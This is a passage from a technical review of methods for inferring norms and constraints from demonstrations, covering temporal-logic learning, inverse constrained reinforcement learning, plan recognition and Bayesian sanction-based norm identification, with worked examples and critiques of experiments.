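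Without a template, the number of possible rules in their language grows roughly as L²ᴺ · 4ᴺ, where L is the number of classes of object and N is the number of relations that a rule joins with "or". With three classes, there are about 1,300 possible rules with two relations and about 47,000 with three relations. The template allows only rules about one class of object and one kind of relation, either touching or lying apart. Cuellar and colleagues checked whether this restriction had distorted the results by running the inference again with a looser template, and the program inferred the same rules from people's demonstrations.

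A template is a prior that gives every rule outside it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. A prior that favours short formulas is less restrictive because it only makes longer ones less probable. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. set the negative logarithm of the prior equal to the formula's size, so each extra unit of size divides the prior probability by e, or about 2.7.

How much the learner can learn depends on the likelihood. If the likelihood is 1 for every rule that fits and 0 for every rule that doesn't, demonstrations can eliminate rules but can't change the relative odds of those that remain. After a thousand trips through c and e, a learner that prefers short formulas would still rank "always true" above G ¬b. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good priors essential to avoid overfitting, but they leave open how to set them. They also warn that a prior can outweigh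 the likelihood in guiding the search.

### Would it have happened anyway?

A rule deserves more credit if the demonstrators would probably not have satisfied it by accident. Kasenberg and Scheutz's contrast with a random policy already relies on this, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues turned the idea into a probability. Let p be the share of the m demonstrations that satisfy φ, and let q be the probability that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. If p is below q, the rule scores nothing. Otherwise

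P(φ | demonstrations) ∝ exp( m · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ] )

The expression in square brackets, the information gain, measures how far the demonstrators depart from chance. It is zero for "always true", which everyone satisfies. If ten travellers split evenly between c and e, then p is 1 and q is 2/3 for G ¬b. The exponent is 10 · ln 1.5 = 4.05, which makes the norm about 58 times as probable as "always true". For "go through c", p is 1/2 and q is 1/3, and the exponent is only 0.59. If one of the ten had gone through b, the exponent for G ¬b would fall to 1.50 but would still be the highest of the three.

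In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' experiment, a robot is given the rules that it must recharge and keep off lava, and has to infer one more rule from five demonstrations on a grid. Out of 930 candidates, the program chose the correct one, that an agent which has stepped in water must dry off before it recharges. This took about 95 seconds, and the program computed q only 172 times. It could skip most candidates because, among rules that the same demonstrations satisfy, a tighter rule never has a higher q and so never scores worse.

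But by the same reasoning, a rule that just lists the demonstrations would score highest, because it is the tightest. It was not a candidate because the small grammar that generated the 930 rules could not express it. The comparison with chance therefore still needs a size limit or a prior. It also does not distinguish a norm from a popular choice. If all ten travellers had gone through c, "go through c" would score 10.99 against 4.05 for G ¬b, although nobody had forbidden the road through e.

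Cuellar and colleagues use the same comparison as a significance test. Their program places objects at random to estimate how often an object would satisfy a rule by chance, multiplies these probabilities over the relevant objects in all the demonstrations, and keeps the rule if the product is below 0.05. They showed 35 people eight arrangements that obeyed twelve rules, without stating the rules, and asked them to make eight more with the same patterns. The program inferred each rule from the arrangements of between 74% and 100% of the participants. When participants tried to write the rules in the formal language themselves, each rule appeared in between 0% and 86% of their answers. In their ordinary English descriptions, the range was 3% to 94%.

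These percentages count the true rules found but ignore any false rules added. The test is also lenient. Each person placed at least two objects of a class in each of eight arrangements, so a rule that 80% of randomly placed objects satisfy would still pass, since the chance of sixteen such objects all satisfying it is about 0.03 (0.8¹⁶). The study offers some evidence on whether random behaviour is a fair contrast. For 15 of the participants, the program compared the demonstrations with arrangements that other people had made before being shown a pattern, instead of with random ones. Both groups rated an arrangement built from the inferred rules, and their ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.87). However, a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small, and people who pack coloured blocks without instructions may behave more randomly than travellers who dislike mud.

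A comparison with chance alone works badly when actions can fail. The likelihood behind the formula above in effect assumes a demonstrator who can foresee how every chance event will turn out, and so has no need to guard against a slip. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace this demonstrator with a planner that cannot see the future. For each candidate φ, they compute an agent that chooses action a with probability

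π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Here s includes the whole history, and Q(s, a) is the expected value of V after the action. At the end of the episode, V equals λ if the trajectory satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. A larger λ makes the agent more likely to satisfy φ, and the program adjusts λ until the agent does so as often as the demonstrators did. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrations' probability under this agent to their probability under an agent that acts at random.

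They tried this on a similar task with six demonstrations. In one of these the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off, and nobody told the program that this was a failure. The scores were:

| Candidate rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Always true | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
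| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores 12 higher than the runner-up, which makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable under the full task. By itself, the prohibition on lava explains the demonstrations much worse than no rule at all, but adding it to the other two parts of the task raises the score from 15 to 27. A learner that tested prohibitions one at a time would have rejected it, because it helps only when the learner also takes into account where the agents were trying to go.

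Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia chose these eight candidates by hand, so the experiment tests the score but not the search. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. address the search by having the program generate violations. Suppose an agent slips into water and then walks to a drying tile, although a shorter way to the charger was open. The detour is surprising unless the shorter way was unacceptable. The program looks for paths like the shorter one, where changing the label from acceptable to unacceptable (or the reverse) would make the demonstrations less surprising. It gives the labelled paths to an ordinary program that learns automata from examples, uses the resulting automaton as its next candidate, and repeats. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. report that one or two demonstrations were enough to identify a task.

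### What labelled violations add

Real violations are better than invented ones. A single trip through b that somebody has marked as wrong eliminates "always true" and every other rule that allows the trip. The learner can then look for the shortest remaining rule. Without violations, this search would return "always true".

*Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) describes a program that finds the smallest formula that every good trace satisfies and no bad trace does. The program treats the unknown formula as a tree with n nodes and describes it with true-or-false variables. Some variables record which symbol is at each node and which nodes are below it. Others record whether the part of the formula rooted at that node holds at each step of each trace. Conditions on the variables express what the operators mean. For example, the value of a "not" node at every step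 must be the opposite of the value of the node below it. The top node must also be true at the first step of every good trace and false at the first step of every bad one. A solver tries n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, stopping at the first size that has a solution.

If one good trip goes through c, another goes through e, and the bad trip goes through b, no formula of size one or two separates the good trips from the bad one. G ¬b, which has size three, separates them, but so does X ¬b ("not b at the next step"), which is the same size. Even with labels, the program still needs varied examples of compliant behaviour. If the only good trip went through c, then F c would separate it from the bad one at size two, and the program would report a requirement to go through c instead of a ban on b.

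Bordais, Neider and Roy proved in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) that this search problem is NP-hard, so almost certainly no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Neider and Gavran's second method handles larger problems by learning small formulas and combining them in a decision tree, though the result may not be the smallest formula overall.

A learner that already has a norm can use labels to revise it. The norm G ¬b forbids too much if somebody marks an ambulance's trip through b as acceptable, and too little if somebody marks a trip through c as wrong. Many changes would fix either mistake, so the learner again needs a reason to prefer one. An obvious choice is the smallest change to the old norm.

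### When the record itself may be wrong

All of these methods assume that the traces are accurate, even if a few of the labels are wrong. Fahim and colleagues avoid this assumption by grouping traces that differ from the record in at most k details, but these groups grow quickly as k increases. A trace of five steps with three propositions contains fifteen truth values, so its group has 16 members if at most one value may be wrong and 1,941 if up to four may be.

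The program extends Neider and Gavran's encoding with a variable for each member of each group, which marks whether the learner relies on that member. Each member the learner relies on must satisfy the formula if the trace was good and break it if the trace was bad. A group counts as an error if the learner relies on none of its members, and the program minimises the share of errors. The encoding is meant to guarantee that no shorter formula meets the same conditions. This guarantee concerns the fit to possible traces, and the true norm may still be a different formula.

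In Fahim and colleagues' main example, the true rule is that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. With a tolerance of 25%, their program returned G(AC → occupied) in three of four tests, which means that the air conditioning is on only when someone is in the room. This reverses the condition and leaves out the heat and the delay. None of the ten formulas the program learned across all the experiments was equivalent to the true one. Fahim and colleagues claim to come closer to the truth than an earlier method for noisy labels, but they judged this by inspection and left a numerical measure of closeness to future work. They also told their program which propositions the formula had to mention. When they gave the earlier method the same hint, it improved a good deal, and in one test it found the same formula in 0.86 seconds instead of 27.

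Part of the problem may be that the learner incurs no penalty for assuming that a record is wrong. Suppose that k is 1 and that all trips on the map start at a. The one-symbol formula "a", which requires only that a trip start there, then separates any number of good trips from any number of bad ones, because each bad record might list the wrong starting point. It is very unlikely that every bad record would contain this mistake and no good record would, but the method treats members of a group as equally acceptable, however many errors they imply. A learner that assigned a probability to each supposed error would reject the formula after a few trips.

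## Prohibitions inferred from what goal-seeking agents avoid

An empty road tells a learner more if it knows where the travellers are going. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's experiment, the ban on lava helped to explain the demonstrations only in combination with the agents' other aims. On the map with three routes, the argument from avoidance has four steps:

1. The travellers want to reach d.
2. The road through b would get them there at least as well as the other two.
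3. They never take it.
4. So b is probably forbidden.

The argument can fail because the travellers' route has other possible explanations. Travellers who seem to be heading for d may have errands in c and e, so going through b wouldn't help them. The road through b may have a drawback that the learner can't see, such as mud or a toll. The travellers may not know that the road exists, although the argument assumes that they do. Or they may have chosen a road long ago and kept to it out of habit.

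Watching more journeys does little to rule out ignorance or habit. If nobody knows about b, travellers pick c or e with probability 1/2 each, just as they would if b were forbidden, so no number of journeys can distinguish ignorance from a ban. If a person always repeats their first trip out of habit, ten of their trips are no better evidence than one.

### Comparing a plan with its alternatives

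*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, by Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi, turns the argument into a procedure. The learner and the demonstrators share a plan library, a collection of recipes for dividing tasks into smaller ones. Flying to Paris, for example, divides into buying a ticket, getting to the airport and taking the flight. The learner treats each observed run as follows:

1. A plan recogniser works back from the actions to the plan and its goal.
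2. Everything in the plan becomes a candidate obligation, and the learner permanently rules out any prohibition on it. A candidate obligation survives only if every later plan for the same task includes it too.
3. A planner lists all the other plans with the same start and goal. Anything that occurs only in these becomes a candidate prohibition, unless the learner has already ruled that out.

Suppose the first traveller goes through c and the second through e. After the first trip, b and e are candidate prohibitions. The second trip removes e from the candidates, leaving b. It also leaves obligations to be at a and at d, which no traveller could have avoided. Oren and Meneguzzi recognise that some of the obligations they find may only reflect a lack of alternatives.

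In this version, a single trip through b permanently rules out a ban on b, even if that trip was a violation. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that counts the trips for and against each ban. If five travellers go through c, four through e and one through b, then nine trips support a ban on b and one counts against it, a ratio of 9. The ratio is 1.5 for e and 1 for c, so a threshold of 2 would pick out only b.

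The printed algorithm would still discard the ban. It never counts evidence against an obligation, so the one trip through b also makes b a candidate obligation, and a final check deletes any pair of norms in which one requires what the other forbids. This is presumably a mistake, and counting each trip that avoids b as evidence against an obligation to go there would fix it.

Oren and Meneguzzi mention only one test, which is unpublished. They ran a simpler version of their method on a simulated road network. It found the norms when every agent complied, but with few runs it also produced many false obligations. They expect false prohibitions when actions differ in cost, and they note that a rational agent may break a norm if the penalty is smaller than the benefit.

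### How much an empty road is worth

Avoiding a short cut is better evidence of a ban than avoiding a detour, but a simple count treats them alike. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a reward function, which might be the travel time with a minus sign. They assume that demonstrators tend to choose well but not perfectly. If C is the set of forbidden things, and actions have certain outcomes, a trajectory ξ has the probability

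P(ξ | C) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids everything in C, and 0 otherwise

Here R(ξ) is the total reward of the trajectory ξ, and β measures how consistently the demonstrators choose the best option. When β is 0 they act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Z(C), the sum of exp(β R(ξ)) over all trajectories that avoid C, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Closing b does not change exp(β R) for anyone who went through c or e, but it removes a term from Z and so makes every observed journey more probable. If the three routes are equally good, Z falls by a third, and ten journeys become (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, times as probable, as in the earlier comparison with random agents. Once the routes differ in reward, the result changes a great deal. With β at 1:

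| Reward of b compared with c and e | Chance that a traveller avoids b when it is open | How much likelier ten journeys are if b is closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 higher | 42% | about 5,300 times |
| equal | 67% | 58 times |
| 1 lower | 84% | 5.4 times |
| 3 lower | 98% | 1.3 times |

A learner that does not know about mud worth three units of reward will therefore arrive at 58 when the right figure is 1.3.

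The probability that b is forbidden also depends on how common bans are, even if the likelihood ratio of 58 is correct. Scobee and Sastry treat all constraint sets as equally probable beforehand. If instead only one road in a hundred is forbidden, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the ten journeys raise the probability that b is forbidden to about 37%.

There are too many sets of constraints to try them all, so Scobee and Sastry build one greedily. The learner starts with no constraints. It finds the state, action or feature whose prohibition would remove the most probability without excluding any demonstration, adds it to C, and repeats. As in Oren and Meneguzzi's basic version, a demonstrator who goes through b even once rules out a ban on b. Scobee and Sastry leave this problem for later work.

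Closing an unused road never makes the demonstrations less probable, so the learner needs a rule for when to stop. If all ten travellers had gone through c, it would close b and then e. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a penalty for each added constraint. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) stop adding constraints when the best remaining candidate would raise the average log-likelihood per journey by no more than a threshold.

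Using the average lets one threshold work for data sets of any size, but the learner then ignores how many journeys it has seen. Closing b raises the average by ln 1.5, or 0.41, whether the learner has seen one journey or a thousand. With a threshold of 0.05, the learner would close b after a single trip through c, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would never close b. Shah and colleagues tried both values, among others. Further journeys can correct the learner only if they pass through places that it had wrongly closed.

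Scobee and Sastry also describe a way to deal with hidden costs. They first learn a reward function from people walking through an empty space, then look for what changes once the space contains an obstacle. The reward function therefore already includes people's existing habits and dislikes. A newcomer can seldom do this, because the norms were usually in place before the newcomer arrived.

### Larger worlds, several tasks and rules about time

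The sum Z and the search through single states both become unmanageable when states are continuous, as they are for most robots. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that scores each pair of state and action between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the network's current scores. The learner then compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrators' and lowers the scores of whatever only the agent does. These two steps alternate, and a penalty keeps the scores near 1 unless there is evidence for lowering them. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, but it needs an environment where the agent can practise.

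The title has become the name of the field. Most of the field's methods take the reward as given because different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, as *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains.

Demonstrations of a single task can reveal prohibitions only on places that would be useful for that task. Travellers bound for d would skip a village off to the side anyway, so only travellers with business there can show whether it is out of bounds. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-Task Demonstrations* (2023), Kim and colleagues therefore infer one shared constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), Qadri, Swamy and colleagues describe the method as a game between two players. The first finds a rewarding policy for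 each task under the current constraint, and the second picks the constraint that, averaged over all the tasks, penalises those policies most relative to the demonstrators.

Anwar and colleagues' network evaluates one state and action at a time, so it cannot represent a rule about the order of events. Cho and colleagues use the same kind of game to learn temporal formulas, which can. In one of their navigation tasks, the true rule was to always avoid red areas and to avoid blue areas until reaching a green one. Apart from small differences in the distances, the learned formula was (G ¬red ∧ ¬blue) U green, which differs from the true rule only if the trajectory starts in a green area. Of the trajectories that satisfied the learned formula, 1.3% broke the true rule. The example formulas for the other three tasks had rates of 0%, 11.2% and 18.5%.

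The results were worse when Cho and colleagues trained new agents under the learned formulas in unfamiliar settings. In the task of fitting a peg into a hole, the agents broke the true rule in 63.3% of attempts, though mostly by small margins. Cho and colleagues partly blame their training method, which treats the constraint as soft and allows some violations in exchange for reward. Nearly all the competing methods had violation rates above 85.9% in the new settings.

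### Demonstrators who want different things

Agents can share constraints but differ in their preferences, as when drivers obey the same speed limit but some take the quick road and others the pretty one. Shah and colleagues try to learn the preferences and the shared constraints together. In their grid world, some agents like grass and others like rocks, but all head for the same corner and none can enter water. The learner receives ten unlabeled journeys from each kind of agent, shuffled together. It estimates which kind of agent made each journey, adjusts the two reward functions to fit, forbids tiles where doing so makes the whole set of journeys more probable, and repeats.

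On a grid of 25 tiles, the learned constraints had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. If each tile is either forbidden or allowed, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong tile on average, and 0.25 means about six.

Another of Shah and colleagues' experiments suggests that most of the learner's advantage over the older methods comes from something other than its two reward functions. Over 50 runs, the learner had an error of 0.0233 when it assumed two kinds of agent and 0.0267 when it assumed only one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The learner also marked some dry tiles as forbidden only because neither kind of agent had a reason to go there.

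### Learning without going near the edge

An agent that has to find out what the demonstrators avoided may break the rules while it practises, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a road. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only compliant demonstrations and has the learner generate hypothetical violations.

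They begin by proving a version of the argument from avoidance, which assumes that the demonstrator follows the best permitted trajectory. For any deviation that lasts a few steps, they add its reward to the most that anyone could earn afterwards without breaking a rule. If the total is higher than the demonstrator's, the deviation must break a rule at some step, because otherwise the demonstrator's trajectory would not be the best one permitted.

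The proof lets the learner conclude that something is certainly forbidden, rather than probably forbidden, but only if the learner knows the reward and how the world works, and the demonstrator plans perfectly. The deviation must also be strictly better, so the theorem does not apply to three equally good routes, where the learner has to rely on the number of journeys. The theorem also does not show which step of the deviation was forbidden.

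Zhang and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, and use the theorem as a guide:

1. The learner fits a model of how the world responds to actions, using the demonstrations.
2. It takes short stretches of the demonstrations, changes the actions slightly at random, and uses the model to predict the results.
3. It keeps the variants that seem to earn more than the original, and treats them as violations.
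4. It trains a neural network to mark these variants as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed. Because it can't tell which step was at fault, it raises the average score of the whole variant.

They first tested this on four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured the overlap between the true and learned forbidden areas as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Their method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives trajectories that may break the rules. Every method had to mark 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison tests how well a method locates the forbidden area but not how well it estimates the area's size.

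In five tasks with simulated robots, the new method learned from 50,000 steps of compliant behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps of poorer behaviour. Agents trained with the new method's constraints spent between 34.6% and 96.8% fewer steps in violation than agents trained with ICSDICE's. In the best case, they spent 2.8 steps out of 1,000 in violation, compared with 87.5 for ICSDICE, but earned a reward of 1,130, compared with 1,257.

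The weak point is the model of the world, which the learner fits to permitted behaviour but then uses to predict what would happen during forbidden behaviour. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the variants close to the demonstrations, and they list the model's quality further from them as a limitation.

### Places from which it is too late

Even a perfect learner may infer a larger forbidden area than the one the demonstrators had in mind. For example, a driver who must not hit a tree also never drives straight at it at full speed from two metres away, because by then neither braking nor steering would prevent a collision. Careful drivers avoid both situations, so both look forbidden to the learner.

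In engineering, the backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including the failure states themselves. Qadri and colleagues prove that an agent required to avoid only the failure states has exactly the same best policies as one required to avoid the whole tube. No number of safe demonstrations can therefore distinguish the two constraints. Qadri and colleagues also prove that a learner with an ideal algorithm will learn the tube if the demonstrators visit every state outside it at least some of the time.

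The same thing happens on a road map. If a one-way street leads only to b, nobody who avoids b will enter the street, so the learner will infer that the street is forbidden too. Scobee and Sastry deliberately forbid any action that leads to a state with no permitted actions, and they repeat this until nothing changes. Oren and Meneguzzi describe the reverse case, a place that can be reached only through forbidden ones. Their method marks it as forbidden, and they consider the mistake harmless because compliant agents can't get there anyway, though it would matter if somebody built another road to the place.

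The tube depends on what the demonstrator can do. Suppose a rule forbids entering a crossing while somebody is on it, and two vehicles approach at 14 metres per second. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, but a lorry that brakes half as hard needs 28. A learner that watches only lorries will conclude that nobody may travel at 14 metres per second within 28 metres of an occupied crossing. If the learner drives a car, it will brake much earlier than the rule requires.

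Qadri and colleagues tested this with two simulated cars that had to steer round a circular obstacle. One car could change its speed and direction more than twice as much as the other. They used Kim and colleagues' method, with about 200 pairs of start and destination. The learned constraint nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car and was visibly larger for the sluggish one. In both cases, it resembled the tube they had computed separately. They suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference because they mostly worked with agile agents.

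A constraint learned from an agent that can stop or turn instantly can safely be applied to other agents, because it covers little more than the failure itself. Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several kinds of agent and keeping only what all of them forbid. This seems the better approach for norms, since a community's rule usually concerns entering the forbidden state, not how quickly a particular agent can stop.

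### Norm or hazard

These calculations do not depend on why the demonstrators avoid something. In Anwar and colleagues' example, travellers can cross a river by two bridges, and a demonstrator takes the longer route because a lion is on the shorter one. Scobee and Sastry imagine a model in which cars can reach 500 kilometres an hour. A real car never exceeds 100, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates at more than 4 metres per second squared, because of its engine. The learner would report both limits as constraints. In Shah and colleagues' grid, the water is impassable.

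By Malle and colleagues' definition, a norm exists only if enough members of the community demand that others follow it. An inferred constraint is therefore a norm if people could do the thing and might gain from it, but others expect them not to. If a sensible person would avoid the thing even with nobody else around, it is only a hazard. Avoidance alone can at best support the claims that people could do the thing and might gain from it, and it supports the second claim only if the learner's reward function already includes every natural drawback.

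Differences between agents can help distinguish a hazard from a prohibition, because a hazard often depends on an agent's build. If lorries avoid a bridge that bicycles cross, the bridge may be weak. But a legal weight limit would produce the same pattern, and the community may have imposed it because the bridge is weak.

A robot that only has to stay out of b doesn't need to know whether b is forbidden or dangerous until there is an emergency. An ambulance may then have permission to enter a forbidden area, but that permission doesn't remove a danger such as a lion. To find out whether b is forbidden or dangerous, the learner would have to see what happens to somebody who goes there.

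## Sanctions as evidence of a prohibition

If a bystander shouts when a traveller enters an area, the area may be forbidden, because somebody objected. A lion attack would instead show that the area is dangerous. People who shout seldom explain why, so the learner has to infer which norm, if any, prompted the shout.

### Looking back from the sanction

One approach is to collect many sanctions and look for what usually happened just before them. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, simulate a park where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents dislike litter, and yell or shake their heads at those who drop it. The learner recognises these reactions as sanctions but doesn't know the reason for them. It proceeds in four steps:

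1. When it sees a sanction, it looks back at the last few actions (three, for example) of the agent on the receiving end. One such episode might be eat, litter, move.
2. It deletes actions that are very common overall, such as moving, on the assumption that they are not what provoked the sanction.
3. It counts the share of episodes in which each action, or sequence of actions, occurs. Those that reach a threshold become candidate prohibitions.
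4. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is a norm, and keeps the ones that the other agent confirms.

In the paper's worked example, eating and littering both occur in all ten episodes, and so does eating followed by littering. Littering followed by eating occurs in five. A threshold of 50% leaves four candidates, and a threshold of 100% still leaves three. More episodes of this kind would not narrow them down further. In an earlier version of the simulation by Savarimuthu and colleagues, an agent that has just eaten litters half the time, so eating comes before every instance of littering.

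The other half of the meals could settle the question, since they end without litter and nobody objects. The method makes almost no use of them, because it calculates how often eating precedes a sanction and not how often a sanction follows eating. In a simulation with 100 agents, four of them punished littering and none punished eating. One learner had seven candidates at a threshold of 25%, three at 50%, and only one at 100%, which was "don't eat". The strictest threshold had left it with a false norm. (Littering occurred in only half of its episodes, which the paper does not explain.)

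The method therefore relies heavily on the fourth step, but a newcomer who can ask about norms and trust the answers has little need to infer them. The second step is also risky. If most drivers speed, the learner will delete speeding as a common action before counting begins.

Savarimuthu and colleagues' learner also drops a norm when it no longer observes anyone enforcing it, which lets it adapt. In a simulation where punishers came and went, all the agents had learned a norm against eating by about step 225 and one against littering by about step 585. But a community that obeys a norm perfectly also produces no sanctions, so the learner would drop the norm even though everyone still follows it.

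### Odds against "no norm"

Cranefield and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using the route as well as the reaction, and by counting the absence of a reaction as evidence too. For each candidate norm n, their learner keeps the odds that n holds compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms. In their experiments the odds start at 0.5. After each journey the learner updates them:

new odds = old odds × P(journey | n) / P(journey | no norm)

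The learner works with odds, so it never has to make the candidates' probabilities add up to 1, which would be wrong here because several norms can hold at once. However, it evaluates each candidate as if it were the only norm in force. Cranefield and colleagues leave sets of norms for later work.

To calculate how probable the reactions are, the learner needs to know at which step each kind of norm counts as violated.

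| Norm | Meaning | Step at which a violation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | Visit n | The last step, if the journey never visits n |
| never(n) | Do not visit n | Every step at n |
| next(m, n) | From m, go straight to n | The step after m, if it is not n |
| not next(m, n) | From m, do not go straight to n | The step after m, if it is n |
| eventually(m, n) | After m, visit n at some point | The last step, if n has not followed m |
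| never(m, n) | After m, do not visit n | Every step at n after the first visit to m |

Three numbers describe how people react. The probability that somebody notices a violation is p_obs, and the probability that somebody who notices it will punish it is p_sanc. At any step, whether or not there is a violation, there is also a small probability p_pun that somebody punishes the traveller out of malice or for a private reason. The learner cannot distinguish this from a real sanction. The probabilities at each step are then:

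| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of n | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) · p_obs · p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) · (1 − p_obs · p_sanc) |
| No violation of n | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

The learner multiplies these over all the steps of the journey.

The route is a separate source of evidence. As in plan recognition, the learner must know where the traveller is going and which routes lead there. It assumes that the traveller takes the norm into account with probability p_comp, the compliance rate, and then picks at random among the routes that comply. Otherwise the traveller picks at random among all of them. If the routes are equally attractive, a complete journey has the probability

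P(route | n) = p_comp · (1 / number of compliant routes) + (1 − p_comp) · (1 / number of routes)

where the first term is zero if the route violates n. It is also zero if no route complies, since a law-abiding traveller would then have stayed at home.

### What one punished trip is worth

In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. Each figure in the table below is the factor by which one trip on the map with three routes multiplies the odds of "never b". The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas with these values, and the paper does not report them.

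| Trip | Factor from the reaction | Both factors, 99% compliance | Both factors, 70% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through c or e, no sanction | 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Through b, sanction at b | 98 | 0.98 | 29 |
| Through b, no sanction | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

A sanction at b has a probability of 0.98 if b is forbidden and 0.01 if there is no norm, so the sanction alone favours "never b" by 98 to 1. But if 99% of travellers take the norm into account, a trip through b is 100 times less likely under the norm (0.01 × 1/3) than without it (1/3). Observing both the trip and the sanction therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged. If nobody reacts to the trip, the odds fall to about 0.0002 of their value before the trip, and it would take about 22 compliant trips to restore them.

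A learner that expects almost everyone to obey norms can see someone punished in b and be no surer that b is forbidden. A norm against entering b should have kept the traveller away, so the trip itself is strong evidence against the norm, which offsets the evidence from the punishment. If the learner instead expects 70% compliance, a trip through b is only about three times less likely under the norm than without it, and seeing the trip punished multiplies the odds of the norm by 29.

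Whether a punished trip through b supports the norm depends on how common violations are compared with groundless punishments, and a newcomer seldom knows either rate. With the paper's values, the trip supports the norm only if more than about 1% of travellers violate the norm. If groundless punishments were ten times rarer, the same trip would raise the odds that the norm exists nearly tenfold, even at 99% compliance.

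A sanction can help identify a norm even when it is weak evidence that one exists. If the norm is "go through c", a trip through b violates it only on arrival at d. Malice is then the only explanation for the shout at b, and the silence at d is also evidence against the norm, so the odds of "go through c" fall to 0.0002 of what they were. One punished trip therefore multiplies the odds of "never b" over "go through c" by about 4,900, whatever the compliance rate. It doesn't help distinguish "never b" from "from a, go straight to c", because the trip violates both at the same step, but trips through e can rule out the latter.

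### A test on a larger graph

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random graph with 35 places. Seven of the 1,932 norms that the six patterns could express on this graph were in force. They compared the method with sanction mining and with Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition, repeating each test 50 times.

Several different norms can permit the same journeys, so they judged the learners by behaviour. Precision is the share of the learner's own journeys that comply with the true norms. Recall is the share of truly compliant journeys that the learner would be willing to make. After 20 observed journeys, the averages were:

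| Travellers who ignore the norms | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Sanction mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

(The paper calls the rates in the left column probabilities of violation. Travellers who ignore the norms can still comply by luck, so actual violations are rarer.)

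The rival methods' performance collapses, although the paper's claim that both reach zero by the twentieth journey is exaggerated, since sanction mining kept some precision at the lowest rate. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-constraint, meaning that the rivals infer so many norms that they reject permitted journeys. This explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred 25 to 27 norms, but sanction mining inferred only 8 to 17, fewer than the Bayesian learner's 18. Even a few false norms seem to be enough to rule out permitted journeys if they are in the wrong places.

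The Bayesian learner's results are less impressive than the comparison suggests. An agent that follows the learned norms still breaks a true norm on about a third of its journeys. When 1% of travellers ignored the norms, precision rose only from 63% after one observation to 65% after 20, while recall rose from 43% to 96%. The learner therefore mostly discovered what it was allowed to do. When 30% ignored the norms, precision rose from 40% to 67%, presumably because there were more violations to learn from.

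In a separate experiment at the 30% rate, sanctions improved precision but reduced recall, possibly because groundless punishments made the learner avoid permitted routes. The paper's conclusion attributes better recall to sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with this result. In *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, a talk about this work, Cranefield puts compliant behaviour at 70% to 99%, well above the paper's figure of roughly 60%.

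The test also favoured the Bayesian method. The true norms all came from the method's six patterns, so the right answers were always among its candidates, while its rivals had to approximate them. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but consider the comparison valid because it scores behaviour, not formulas. This answers only part of the objection, since a learner that can't represent a norm will also struggle to behave as the norm requires. The simulated travellers also chose their routes by the same procedure that the learner assumed, which real travellers would not follow so closely.

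### Norms too many to list

Updating the odds of every candidate norm is possible with 1,932 candidates but not with an unlimited number. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of parts. Each rule has a probability, and these probabilities determine each norm's prior. The hypothesis that there is no norm gets half of the total prior probability, and short, general norms get more than long, specific ones.

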